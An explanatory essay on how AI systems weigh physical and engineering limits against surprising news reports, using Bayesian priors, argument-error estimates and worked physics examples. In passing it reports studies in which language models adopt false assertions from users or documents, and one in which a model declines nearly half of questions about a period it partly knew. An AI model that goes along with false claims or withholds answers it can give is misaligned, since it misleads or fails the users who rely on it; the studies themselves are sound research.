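# Should an AI Trust Physical and Engineering Reasoning over Conflicting News Reports?

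## The conflict and the two ways to get it wrong

AI systems that answer questions about current affairs draw on what a language model learned in training and on news reports that a search tool retrieves. The two usually agree, but sometimes a report conflicts with what the model has learned about physics, engineering or how institutions work, and the system has to decide which to rely on. Computer scientists study this problem as "knowledge conflict". Philosophers have argued for centuries about when to take another person's word for something improbable, which is an older version of the same problem.

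Two invented cases show the difficulty. In the first, a respected national newspaper reports that a start-up's sealed, refrigerator-sized box has supplied a house with one kilowatt of electricity continuously for six months. The company says the box contains no fuel and takes in nothing from outside. Over six months, one kilowatt adds up to roughly 4,400 kilowatt-hours. A very good lithium battery the size of a refrigerator would run flat in two or three weeks, so a hidden battery cannot explain that much energy. If the story is right, the box breaks the conservation of energy, the law that energy never appears from nothing.

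In the second case, three respected newspapers report that soldiers have arrested the prime minister of a stable democracy on the orders of her defense minister. The model's training data covered this country well. The country's army has stayed out of politics for a century, and the prime minister won her last election easily. All of this makes the arrest very improbable but not impossible, and in this case it happened.

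Suppose the system's builders give it the rule "trust the physics", which in its general form means rejecting any report that conflicts with how the world is known to work. The system then handles the box correctly, but tells a user in the capital that there has been no coup. With the rule "trust the press", it gets the arrest right but accepts the report about the box. Trusting physics on physical matters and the press on political ones also fails, because newspapers sometimes get political stories wrong and can truthfully report physical results that sound impossible. For example, a heater that delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity sounds like the same offense as the box, but heat pumps do this in ordinary houses by moving heat in from outdoors. Whether to believe a report depends instead on how firmly background knowledge excludes the claim and how likely such a report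 would be to appear if the claim were false.

### Where a model's beliefs come from

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its predictions. Facts that recur in the writing affect the weights, which is why a model can later name the capital of France without looking it up. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge, the field's usual term. A plainer name is model knowledge, meaning what a model can answer from training alone, without a supplied document. "Belief" is shorthand for the same thing and doesn't imply that the model has an inner life.

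A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Developers now release new models every few months, but the training data still lag behind current events. Anthropic's model page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1. OpenAI's *Compare models* gives cutoffs of May 18 and June 1, 2026, for two of its latest models. A news story from December 2026 comes about half a year after all three cutoffs.

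A model's knowledge also doesn't end cleanly at its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about recent news events and looked for the dates at which their answers got abruptly worse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two such drops, in February 2023 and in December 2024, the second close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. It declined to answer nearly half the questions about events between those dates. Models also misstated their own cutoffs. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, although its answers held up until late 2024. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a model that doesn't know when its knowledge ends is poorly placed to tell whether a surprising report is false or describes something too recent for it to know about.

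A model may fail to give a fact even when it learned that fact in training. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 could usually give the new province for an old address when the question mentioned the reform. When it didn't, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. They mostly gave the old province, either alone or first. Adding "as of" with a recent month and year to the question fixed this almost completely for some models and only partly for others.

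The usual remedy is to give the model documents. A search tool finds pages, and the system copies their text into the prompt with the user's question, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that processes the story of the arrest today will have no trace of it tomorrow unless the search tool fetches it again. A system may also have no search, because an organization's administrator can disable it, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

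A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a supplied document and model knowledge, or between two documents. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also includes user instructions and the output of software tools among the sources that can contradict model knowledge. A 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, as summarized in *MillStone* (2025), adds conflicts within model knowledge itself. The Vietnamese provinces seem to be an example, since the same weights hold both the old map and the new one. In the sealed box case, a document conflicts with model knowledge. If a fourth newspaper denied the arrest, the documents would also conflict with one another.

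In a 2024 study that Augenstein describes, her group gave models doctored passages, some about facts that never change and some about facts that change often or depend on viewpoint. The passages changed the models' answers more easily on the facts that never change. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result may not hold now, but it isn't safe to assume that models are hardest to mislead about fixed facts. Augenstein also reports that conflicts are rare in what real searches retrieve, and that experiments with made-up passages exaggerate their effect. That seems right for routine questions, but startling news is a likely exception.

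### Terms for weighing a report against a limit

A constraint is a physical, engineering or institutional limit that would have to be broken or bypassed for a reported claim to be true. For example, a two-liter jug cannot hold three liters. Some constraints are much firmer than others. Nobody has ever broken the conservation of energy, but engineers regularly exceed the limits of last year's batteries, and a law against arresting the prime minister does not physically prevent the arrest.

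Mechanistic reasoning means inferring what can or cannot happen from how the parts of a system work. Someone who knows that a car's battery is dead can infer without statistics about cars that the engine won't start, because the starter motor needs current. The battery arithmetic for the sealed box is the same kind of reasoning. Its conclusions are only as reliable as the reasoner's understanding of the parts. For example, a reader who concludes that no heater can deliver more heat than the electricity it uses is wrong about heat pumps, which also bring in heat from the outdoor air. This is an example of argument error, where the reasoning behind a constraint is itself mistaken or does not apply.

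The structural prior is the probability we give a claim before counting the report, based on constraints and base rates (how often that sort of thing happens). If a friend is due on the six o'clock train, the structural prior that she arrives more than an hour late might be 5%, based on how the line usually runs. If she then texts that she is stuck outside the station, we count that text separately. The structural prior for the box is close to zero. The prior for the arrest is also low, but much higher than for the box, because armies have seized power before.

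The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a smoke alarm sounds on 95 of every 100 evenings with a kitchen fire, and on 5 of every 100 evenings without one because somebody burns the toast, the ratio is 95 to 5, or 19. An alarm that sounded every evening would have a ratio of 1 and would provide no evidence of a fire.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines a structural prior and a likelihood ratio into one figure. If the model's training data ended in June, it would have no record of a December arrest whether or not the arrest took place. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the missing record is not evidence either way.

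Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 such days. Calibration alone isn't enough. If one startling story in twenty proves true, a system that gives every startling story a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help distinguish the arrest story from the box story.

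### Accepting the false report, rejecting the true one

A system can accept a false report or reject a true one. False adoption is when a model gives a false claim from a supplied document as its answer. A common cause is source deference, which means accepting a claim because of who is said to have made it. In the case of the box, the claim is attributed to a respected newspaper. False adoption harms the user who puts savings into the start-up, and then anyone who reads the model's summary and mistakes it for independent confirmation.

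Rejecting the report of the arrest harms different people. A user in the capital asks whether it is safe to go out and is told that the story is a hoax. This answer also harms the journalists who got the story right, because it implies that they made it up. Chatbots have made both errors with real news.

The harm can also be less obvious. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less strict American standards and showed no uncertainty about whether they were current, although the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024. The prompt didn't mention the new limit, so the model didn't reject a report of it. But a model that did reject such a report would harm the same workers, who would go without treatment.

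The philosopher William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that knowing the truth and avoiding error are separate duties, since someone who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. James was defending religious faith against W. K. Clifford, who wanted people to suspend judgment until the evidence was sufficient. James summarized Clifford's policy as "Better risk loss of truth than chance of error" and replied that this is also a gamble. But he thought it wise to suspend judgment when nothing forces a decision, as with most questions about nature. Judgment about the box can therefore wait for an independent test, but the user in the capital can't wait for one.

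People lean toward doubt when they judge news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news items. Participants told true from false fairly well, rating true news 1.12 standard deviations higher. They were also somewhat better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay conclude that getting people to accept true news would help more than making them warier. Fact-checkers had already exposed the false items, which may have made them easier to spot than a false story in a good newspaper.

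Older language models erred the other way, mostly going along with whatever the prompt asserted. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in one experiment with 27 models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions on their own, then again with a right or wrong assertion attributed to a user or a document. When a model's first answer was wrong and the assertion was right, it switched to the right answer 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the question set. When its first answer was right and the assertion was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time.

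That experiment tested models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, which are well behind the current ones, on common sense and school arithmetic. The percentages probably don't carry over to a 2026 model with a newspaper article in its prompt. The reason for measuring both rates still applies, because a model can score perfectly on accepting corrections by always agreeing with the document, or on resisting falsehoods by never agreeing, without distinguishing true documents from false ones.

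### The report, the fact and the response

People discussing these conflicts often confuse three questions: what claim the report contains, whether the claim is true, and what the model should tell the user or do.

A user who asks for a summary of the article about the box wants to know what is in the article. If the model writes that the box contains a hidden power cable, the summary is wrong, even if there really is a cable. If the user asks whether the box works, the model is wrong to just repeat the article. *Task Matters*, a 2025 paper on conflicts of this kind, reports from its experiments that the same passage can help or harm, depending on whether the task calls for the passage's content or the model's own knowledge.

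Researchers' tests also divide along this line. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) contrasts its test with an earlier one, FaithEval, part of which rewards a model for following a passage that contradicts the facts. In *FutureBench*, the correct answer is always the factual one, even when the prompt tells the model to put the passage first. The same answer could pass one test and fail the other, so a score for "handling conflicts" means little unless the reader knows whether the test rewards following the passage or the facts.

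Lai and Huang also test how a passage changes a model's answer. They first ask the question with no passage and instruct the model to abstain if it cannot answer. Then they ask again with a passage that supports the true answer, one that supports a planted false answer, or one that leaves the question open. Comparing the answers shows whether a false passage replaced a correct answer or supplied one where the model had abstained. They count abstentions separately from wrong answers, which seems fair. A model has plenty of information about the box without a document, but it has none about an arrest after its cutoff, so "I don't know" is the right reply there.

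What the system should say or do depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that the arrest happened. That is more than enough to advise a traveler to postpone a flight, but far too little to publish a headline. The system should not raise the estimate because a coup would be dangerous, or lower it because a false alarm would be embarrassing, since neither is evidence about whether the arrest happened.

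Developers have to make some choices about a model's response that evidence about the event can't settle. A developer might decide, for example, that a model should always name the newspaper behind a surprising claim and give its own reasons for doubt. Some developers write their choices down. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behavior of its models, and the company uses the text in training.

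Under that policy, a decent answer about the box would be that the newspaper does report it, but that the claim conflicts with the conservation of energy and is almost certainly wrong, and that nobody should invest until an independent laboratory has measured the box's energy input and output. About the arrest, the model could answer that three newspapers report it, that it would be out of character for the country, and that the reported date is after the model's training data ends. It could add that a user in the capital should stay indoors and keep checking the news.

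## Turning a physical or engineering argument into a probability

To turn a feeling that a story can't be right into a structural prior, a system has to state the claim exactly, write the constraint as an inequality, list the assumptions behind the inequality, and check whether the reported event might break any of them.

Suppose a local paper reports that an electric bus charged for five minutes and then drove 400 kilometers. City buses use about 1.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometer, so the claim is that roughly 480 kilowatt-hours went into the battery in a twelfth of an hour. A charger can't deliver more energy than its power multiplied by the time:

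480 kWh ≤ power × 1/12 hour, so power ≥ 5,760 kW

That is far more than bus chargers normally deliver. But the inequality assumes that the battery started empty, this bus uses about as much energy as others, and all the energy came through a cable. Some operators swap an empty battery for a full one, which takes only a few minutes, and a reporter could easily call that charging.

So the inequality shows only that the story and the assumptions can't all be true, not that the story is false. Deciding which of them to reject takes most of the effort.

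### How firmly different limits hold

Arithmetic and accounting identities always hold, so when a report conflicts with one, one of the numbers is wrong or doesn't mean what it seems to. Suppose a company reports total sales of $10 billion while its three divisions report $5 billion, $4 billion and $3 billion. The divisions probably sold $2 billion of goods to one another, which the company leaves out of its total.

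Conservation laws and the laws of thermodynamics are nearly as firm. They rest on observation, but nobody has found a way around them in well over a century of trying. They limit the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. The limit is 1 minus the temperature of the surroundings divided by the temperature of the heat source, both in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). For an engine that runs on heat at 500 kelvins in surroundings at 300, the limit is 1 − 300/500, or 40%. If a report gives 60% for such an engine, either a measurement is wrong or the engine has another source of energy.

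Material limits are firm for a given material, but a better material can raise them. A hanging wire snaps under its own weight at a length that depends on its strength and density. That length is about 26 kilometers for good steel wire, so a 100-kilometer steel wire would snap. The strongest carbon fibers could in principle reach about 400 kilometers.

Production rates and lead times are weaker grounds for doubting a report. If an airline says it received forty airliners in March from a factory that builds ten a month, the report may still be true, because the factory could have delivered thirty that it had built earlier and parked outside until their seats arrived.

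Institutional habit is the weakest kind of constraint. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, normally changes interest rates only at scheduled meetings, but it cut them twice between meetings in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. Institutions tend to break their habits in a crisis, and crises are also when they tend to be in the news. The rate at which they break habits in quiet years is therefore too low a base rate for judging a report during a crisis.

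Many arguments mix several of these, and people tend to cite the firmest one. The objection to the bus story depends on how powerful bus chargers are, which changes from year to year, although the objection sounds like an appeal to the conservation of energy.

### Limits that expire

The theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines will be the same in 2050 as it is now. Records and typical figures can change because they only describe what people have achieved so far, and a language model's training data covers them only up to its cutoff.

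Factoring records are a good example. RSA, a common encryption method, uses a public number that is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages. The company behind RSA published a list of such numbers in 1991 as a challenge (Hall, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

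If a model's training data ended in June, the record in that data would be 829 bits, and the model could wrongly treat this as a limit. A better way to judge what is possible is to compare the work required with the computers available. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the 2020 record took about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is the work of one processor core for a year. Emmanuel Thomé, who was on the team that set that record, told Hall that the 862-bit number should take roughly three times as much work. That is about 8,000 core-years, or ten months on 10,000 cores, which many organizations could afford.

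Factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That works out to around 1,100 graphics processors running at once. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) points out that the work needed coordinated computing capacity but no new algorithm. Anyone who had done this arithmetic in August would have given a new record a fairly high structural prior.

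A report that someone had factored a 2,048-bit number with the same methods would be less credible, because Ivezic puts that size beyond the reach of ordinary computers. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys, but 2,048-bit keys remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). These judgments assume known methods, so they can't refute a report of a much faster one.

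An estimate of this kind has failed before. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, estimated that a 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. Volunteers factored it in 1994, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. Rivest's estimate was for 1977 technology, and it misleads anyone who forgets that condition.

Factoring reports are unusual because a reader can check them without trusting anybody. Weis (2026) printed both primes in *RSA-896*. They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as the number RSA-896 does. A wrong pair of primes would pass this test about one time in 400, and a computer can multiply the full numbers instantly.

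### Forty liters of water from air

Most reports don't come with a proof, so the system has to work out the physics itself. Suppose a magazine reports that a device that uses no electricity or fuel draws 40 liters of water a day from the air.

Water vapor gives off heat when it condenses. *Deep Radiative Cooling Passive Dew Collection* (Zamir, Drechsler and Howell, 2019) gives the amount as 2,500,000 joules per kilogram, minus 2,400 for each degree Celsius above freezing. At 20 °C, that is 2.45 million joules, or 0.68 kilowatt-hours, for each liter of water. Condensing 40 liters a day therefore releases about 27 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 1.1 kilowatts.

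The 27 kilowatt-hours is heat that the vapor releases as it condenses, so the device has to get rid of it rather than supply it. Water condenses only on a surface colder than the surrounding air, and heat doesn't flow by itself from a cold surface into warmer air. Without power, the device needs something colder than the surface to send the heat to. For most passive devices this is the sky, since a surface facing a clear sky can radiate heat into space and cool below the air temperature.

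The water collected in a day can't exceed the area of the surface multiplied by the most that a square meter can collect in that time. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of the Dew-Harvesting Technology*, calculate a ceiling of about 60 grams per square meter per hour in air with 100% humidity. Even around the clock, this is only 1.4 liters a day, so 40 liters would take 28 square meters. The model of Zamir and colleagues allows up to 87 grams an hour, which reduces the area to 19 square meters. Real passive collectors typically produce 0.2 to 0.6 liters per square meter per day, so they would need between 67 and 200 square meters.

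A wardrobe-sized device with one square meter facing the sky therefore falls short by a factor of at least about twenty. It does worse in dry air. Dong and colleagues find that a plain black surface on a typical rooftop at 20 °C collects nothing until the humidity reaches 74%.

This excludes a small, sky-cooled device that condenses vapor without power. It doesn't exclude everything that a magazine might call a passive water device. The heat can leave by another route:

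- A hidden or unmentioned power supply could run a refrigeration circuit, as in a household dehumidifier. At around two liters per kilowatt-hour, 40 liters would take 20 kilowatt-hours a day. Solar panels could supply that, and "off-grid" could turn into "passive" somewhere between the engineer and the headline.
- Cold water could carry the heat away. Warming 4.7 tonnes of stream water by 5 °C absorbs all 27 kilowatt-hours.
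- Sunlight could do the work. Some devices soak up vapor in a salt or a spongy material and then use the sun to drive it out again as hot vapor. Hot vapor can condense on a surface that is warmer than the outside air, so the heat can escape into the air after all.

A system that applied the sky-cooling ceiling to a solar device would rule out yields that thermodynamics allows. A solar device that uses 0.68 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per liter needs about 4.5 square meters to make 40 liters a day in a sunny place that gets 6 kilowatt-hours per square meter a day. Designs that reuse the heat could do better. *High-yield atmospheric water capture via bioinspired material segregation* (2023) derives the ideal limit for recovering water from a salt solution with solar heat. With heat at 100 °C and a solution in balance with air at 50% humidity, that limit is nearly 50 liters a day from one square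 meter, though a real device would get far less.

The water might also come from fog, whose droplets are already liquid rather than vapor. A net can catch them without shedding any heat, so the calculation would not apply.

The reported figure could also come from an ordinary mistake. Forty fluid ounces are 1.2 liters, and 40 liters a month are 1.3 liters a day, both within reach of an ideal square meter. A best-day figure can't explain the claim for a wardrobe-sized device, because the ceiling already assumes perfect conditions, but it could explain a claim about a 30-square-meter array that yields much less in most weeks. The device's size is therefore the first thing to find out about the story.

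Calculated limits have been revised before. For decades, researchers took about 0.8 liters per square meter per day as the upper limit for dew collection, and a later estimate lowered it to 0.7. Both were based on the assumption that dew forms on the same surface that radiates the heat. Zamir and colleagues dropped that assumption and calculated 1.5 liters, mainly because their design could also work during the day. Their figure is still a prediction, because they tested the idea with an electric cooler in place of the radiating surface. Someone who treated 0.7 liters as an absolute limit would have been wrong to reject a report of 1.2 liters, but right to reject a report of 40. A claim that exceeds a calculated limit by a factor of two could easily be true, but for a claim that exceeds it by a factor of twenty to be true, the calculation would have to contain an enormous mistake.

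### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include such mistakes in a probability. They were writing about catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, but their reasoning applies to any claim that an argument makes very improbable. An expert who calculates a chance of one in a billion has given the probability on the condition that the argument is sound. The probability that anyone should actually believe has two parts:

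P(claim) = P(sound) × P(claim given sound) + P(flawed) × P(claim given flawed)

In their example, the calculated chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. They suppose that if there is a flaw, the chance of the catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the calculated figure. Almost all of the total comes from argument error, so a more precise calculation would make almost no difference. The same correction applies when an expert calls something completely impossible, because that only sets P(claim given sound) to zero. The correction hardly matters for a claim that starts at 10%.

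*Probing the Improbable* also gathers some evidence on how often arguments fail. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on getting them right. A safety analysis for an American accelerator had about 30 steps, and if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole chain would fail 0.3% of the time. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A calculation can produce a number that small, but these error rates are far too high for anyone to be that sure the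 calculation is right.

The error rate of biomedical papers doesn't apply to the conservation of energy, though, because that law has survived every test anyone has devised, while only a few reviewers have checked a new paper. Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations, each with its own chance of failing. For the water device, the theory is thermodynamics, which is almost certainly right, and the calculation is short and easy to repeat. Nearly all the risk is in the model, in which the device is a small surface that can lose heat only to the sky.

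This is why the exact wording of the claim matters so much. The narrow claim is that a sealed, unpowered device with one square meter facing the sky averages 40 liters a day from vapor. The chance that the calculation is off by a factor of twenty might be one in a thousand, and the chance that the claim is true in that case one in a hundred, which gives a structural prior of about 1 in 100,000. The headline claim is only that a device makes 40 liters a day without being plugged in. There might be a 40% chance that the calculation doesn't apply, because the device is large, runs on sunlight, or stands in fog, and a 25% chance that the headline is true if so, which gives 10%. All these inputs are rough guesses, but stating them lets a reader dispute them.

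The fact that scientists have been wrong before doesn't justify believing just any claim, because the formula multiplies the probability that the argument is flawed by the probability that the claim is true in that case. Even if the conservation of energy had an exception, this particular start-up would be very unlikely to have found it and put it in a refrigerator-sized box. A flaw in the case against a claim is also not evidence for the claim, since many bad arguments have true conclusions.

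Ord and colleagues answer a different objection, that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the probability as raise it. That may be true for moderate probabilities. But when the calculated probability is close to zero, it has almost no room to fall, so any significant change due to doubt about the argument must be an increase.

The best way to lower the chance of argument error is to find a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. The collider analysis used three arguments. First, tiny black holes would evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, which would make collisions in nature as dangerous as those in the machine. Third, if that was also wrong, black holes able to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

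If the magazine says that the water device works in a closed room, there is a second argument against it. Air at 20 °C and 50% humidity contains less than 9 grams of vapor per cubic meter, so a room of 50 cubic meters holds less than half a liter. Collecting 40 liters would take all the vapor in about 4,600 cubic meters of air. This would rule out the indoor claim even if the heat calculation were wrong.

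### Four arguments that failed

Invented probabilities for argument error are easier to trust after a look at some confident arguments that failed.

In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth by calculating how long a molten ball would take to cool to its present state. His later estimates were between 20 and 40 million years, but the true figure is about 4.5 billion. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside and was unknown when Kelvin started, so they count it as a failure of theory. Later geophysicists have judged that Kelvin made a bigger error by assuming that heat moves through the whole interior as slowly as it does through solid rock. The engineer John Perry challenged this assumption in 1895. He showed that the Earth could be billions of years old if its deep interior carries heat more easily,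 for instance because the material slowly flows. If the geophysicists are right, Kelvin's main mistake was in his model, and Perry was able to find it without any new physics.

Eighteenth-century scholars had heard many stories of stones falling from the sky, and most didn't believe them. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues examined a stone that French villagers had seen fall in 1768. They concluded that it was an ordinary earthly rock, probably one that lightning had struck. The mistake was to assume that space contains no loose rocks, so a stone on the ground had to come from the Earth. In 1803 some 3,000 stones fell near the town of L'Aigle. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went there, compared the accounts of witnesses in separate villages with the stones on the ground, and convinced most of his colleagues that the stones had fallen from the sky.

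In January 1920, a *New York Times* editorial mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in space. The writer assumed that a rocket moves by pushing on the air. It actually pushes on its own exhaust, as Newton's laws imply, and Goddard had already fired small rockets in a vacuum chamber. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. The editorial relied on a constraint that was never part of physics, and a language model that recalls a law imperfectly can make the same mistake.

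The fourth case comes from medicine. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. It seemed clear that suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of these patients drugs that did so. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs did suppress. In its 1991 results for two of the drugs, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats as expected, but the assumption that this would reduce deaths was wrong. If a news report in 1985 had said that these drugs were killing people, many cardiologists would have found it absurd, even though it was true.

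We can't estimate how often such arguments fail from these cases, because they are famous for having failed. Nobody keeps a list of the perpetual motion machines that physicists correctly rejected. Estimating the failure rate would require a set of arguments collected before their outcomes were known, and the retraction figures are only a weak substitute. The cases do show where arguments go wrong. No well-tested law failed in any of them. Heat conduction, gravity and Newton's laws all held, and even the heart drugs had their intended effect on heartbeats. The errors were in assumptions about what else was present, or in a link that nobody had tested. That is a reason to focus on the list of assumptions, and to be more doubtful of mechanistic reasoning about bodies and economies, which involves many links that are hard to test, than of reasoning about heat and energy.

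### How well models do this themselves

When a language model makes the argument, its mistakes add to the chance that the argument is flawed. Two 2026 studies measured some of these mistakes.

*PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that an experiment can't work. Experts prepared 683 plans for measuring things like heartbeat or muscle activity with sensors. Of these, 232 were valid, 74 had minor problems and 377 had a fatal flaw. One of the fatally flawed plans uses radar to detect a person's breathing through a metal plate that blocks radar waves. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, sorted the plans into the three groups under four ways of prompting.

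The best combination of model and prompting scored 53.0 out of 100, compared with 30.5 for random guessing, on a measure that gives the three groups equal weight and counts both misses and false alarms. Two human experts caught 96.5% of the fatal flaws and graduate students caught 93.8%, while the models averaged 58.4%. Of the models, GPT-5.5 caught the most, at 83.8%, but it was poor at telling the three groups apart. The models also flagged about one in five of the valid plans as having a problem. So for plans like these, a model is about three times as likely to report a fatal flaw when there is one as when the plan is valid. The ratio may be somewhat higher, because some of the false alarms were only for minor problems. Such a report is useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be if the error rate were one in a thousand.

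Liu and colleagues examined 76 of the misses from the best setting. In 54% of them, the model failed to account for the relevant constraint, and in the rest it detected the problem but classified it as minor. The models trailed the experts by about 25 percentage points on flaws that are visible on the surface and by about 50 on flaws that take several steps of inference to find. The researchers think that models treat a complete, professional-looking procedure as a sign that the physics is sound. A well-written article about a water device could mislead a model in the same way.

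Asking for longer reasoning didn't help much and slightly increased false alarms. Agreement between repeated attempts was more informative. When a model gave the same verdict all three times, it was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% when its verdicts differed. A system could therefore run its physical argument several times and raise P(flawed) when the answers differ, though even unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in five.

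The study is limited because its plans were artificial and all from one branch of biomedical engineering, its expert comparison involved only two people, and stronger models have come out since. The water arithmetic is also much easier for a model than finding a metal plate in a page of technical detail. In both cases, the harder part is noticing the assumption that matters.

A model's correct physics answer can also rest on unreliable reasoning. A survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, separates plain failures from performance that looks adequate but changes with small variations in the question. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, measured the second kind. They wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems, changing only one detail, and used algebra software to prove that this detail can't affect the answer. In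 one problem, the model has to calculate the kinetic energy of a moving object, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the laboratory. The small model Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas. But the probability it assigned to that answer was almost three times as high with a floor of 10 square meters as with one of 80.

Mishra and colleagues called a set sensitive if the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive on 50.0% of the 140 sets in the main test, and Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, on 22.9%. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the right answer. In one problem the answer was a torque of 6.928 newton-meters, and mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 reduced the probability of the right answer more than 20,000-fold. A simple classifier using Qwen's internal activity predicted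 which sets would be sensitive before the model answered, but it was not clearly better than a measure that needs less computation, the model's uncertainty about its next word. Switching off four small components of the model largely removed the effect in a group of 20 strongly affected sets.

Both main models date from 2024 and are far smaller than those now used to process news, so the percentages probably don't carry over. If the weakness itself does, it would matter a good deal, because news articles are full of numbers that have nothing to do with the physics, and even the reported figure shouldn't affect the calculation of the limit. It seems sensible to withhold the claim of 40 liters until the model has calculated the most that a square meter of surface can collect, although neither study tested whether this helps.

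## Judging what a news report is worth as evidence

The structural prior for the water device doesn't take the magazine's story into account. To decide how much evidence the story adds, the system has to find out how the story came about.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

Editors usually write the headlines, and they have to keep them short. If the headline is "Passive device pulls 40 liters of water a day from air", but in the text the founder only expects a full-size device to produce "up to" 40 liters, the AI should weigh the founder's claim instead of the headline.

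The system should then find out who made the claim first. The magazine may have taken it from a technology website, the website from a press release, and the press release from a test by one of the company's engineers. Qualifications like "in humid weather" tend to be left out as a claim is repeated, so the system should judge the earliest version it can find.

It also matters what that person could have observed, because an honest source may repeat a claim they were in no position to check. The engineer could have weighed the water in the tank every morning, while the founder may only have read the engineer's spreadsheet. An investor who visited for an hour could have seen water dripping, but that would look much the same at 1 liter a day as at 40.

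Other outlets confirm a claim only if they have their own access to the facts, for instance because they sent a reporter with a container and a scale. An outlet that rewrites the magazine's story doesn't confirm it. Signs of a rewrite include the same quotations and odd figures. Ten rewrites of one press release are one piece of evidence, although a search tool returns them as ten documents.

Finally, the system should look for corrections, both on the original page and in later coverage. Outlets that copied a story often don't copy the correction. The lack of a correction means little when the story is a day old, and somewhat more when experts have had months to dispute it.

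### Conflicts that disappear on a closer reading

Sometimes this is enough to remove the conflict, because the report claims less than it seemed to.

A news report may describe a plan. If the headline is "City's buses charge in five minutes" but the article is about chargers the city has ordered for 2029, the power of today's chargers isn't evidence against the report. The claim to judge is that the city placed the order, which a reporter can easily check.

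A news report may describe a laboratory result. "New battery charges in one minute" could be true of a cell the size of a coin. If the cell holds 0.1 watt-hours, charging it in a minute takes 6 watts, about as much as a small phone charger supplies. Charging a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery in the same time would take 3,600 kilowatts.

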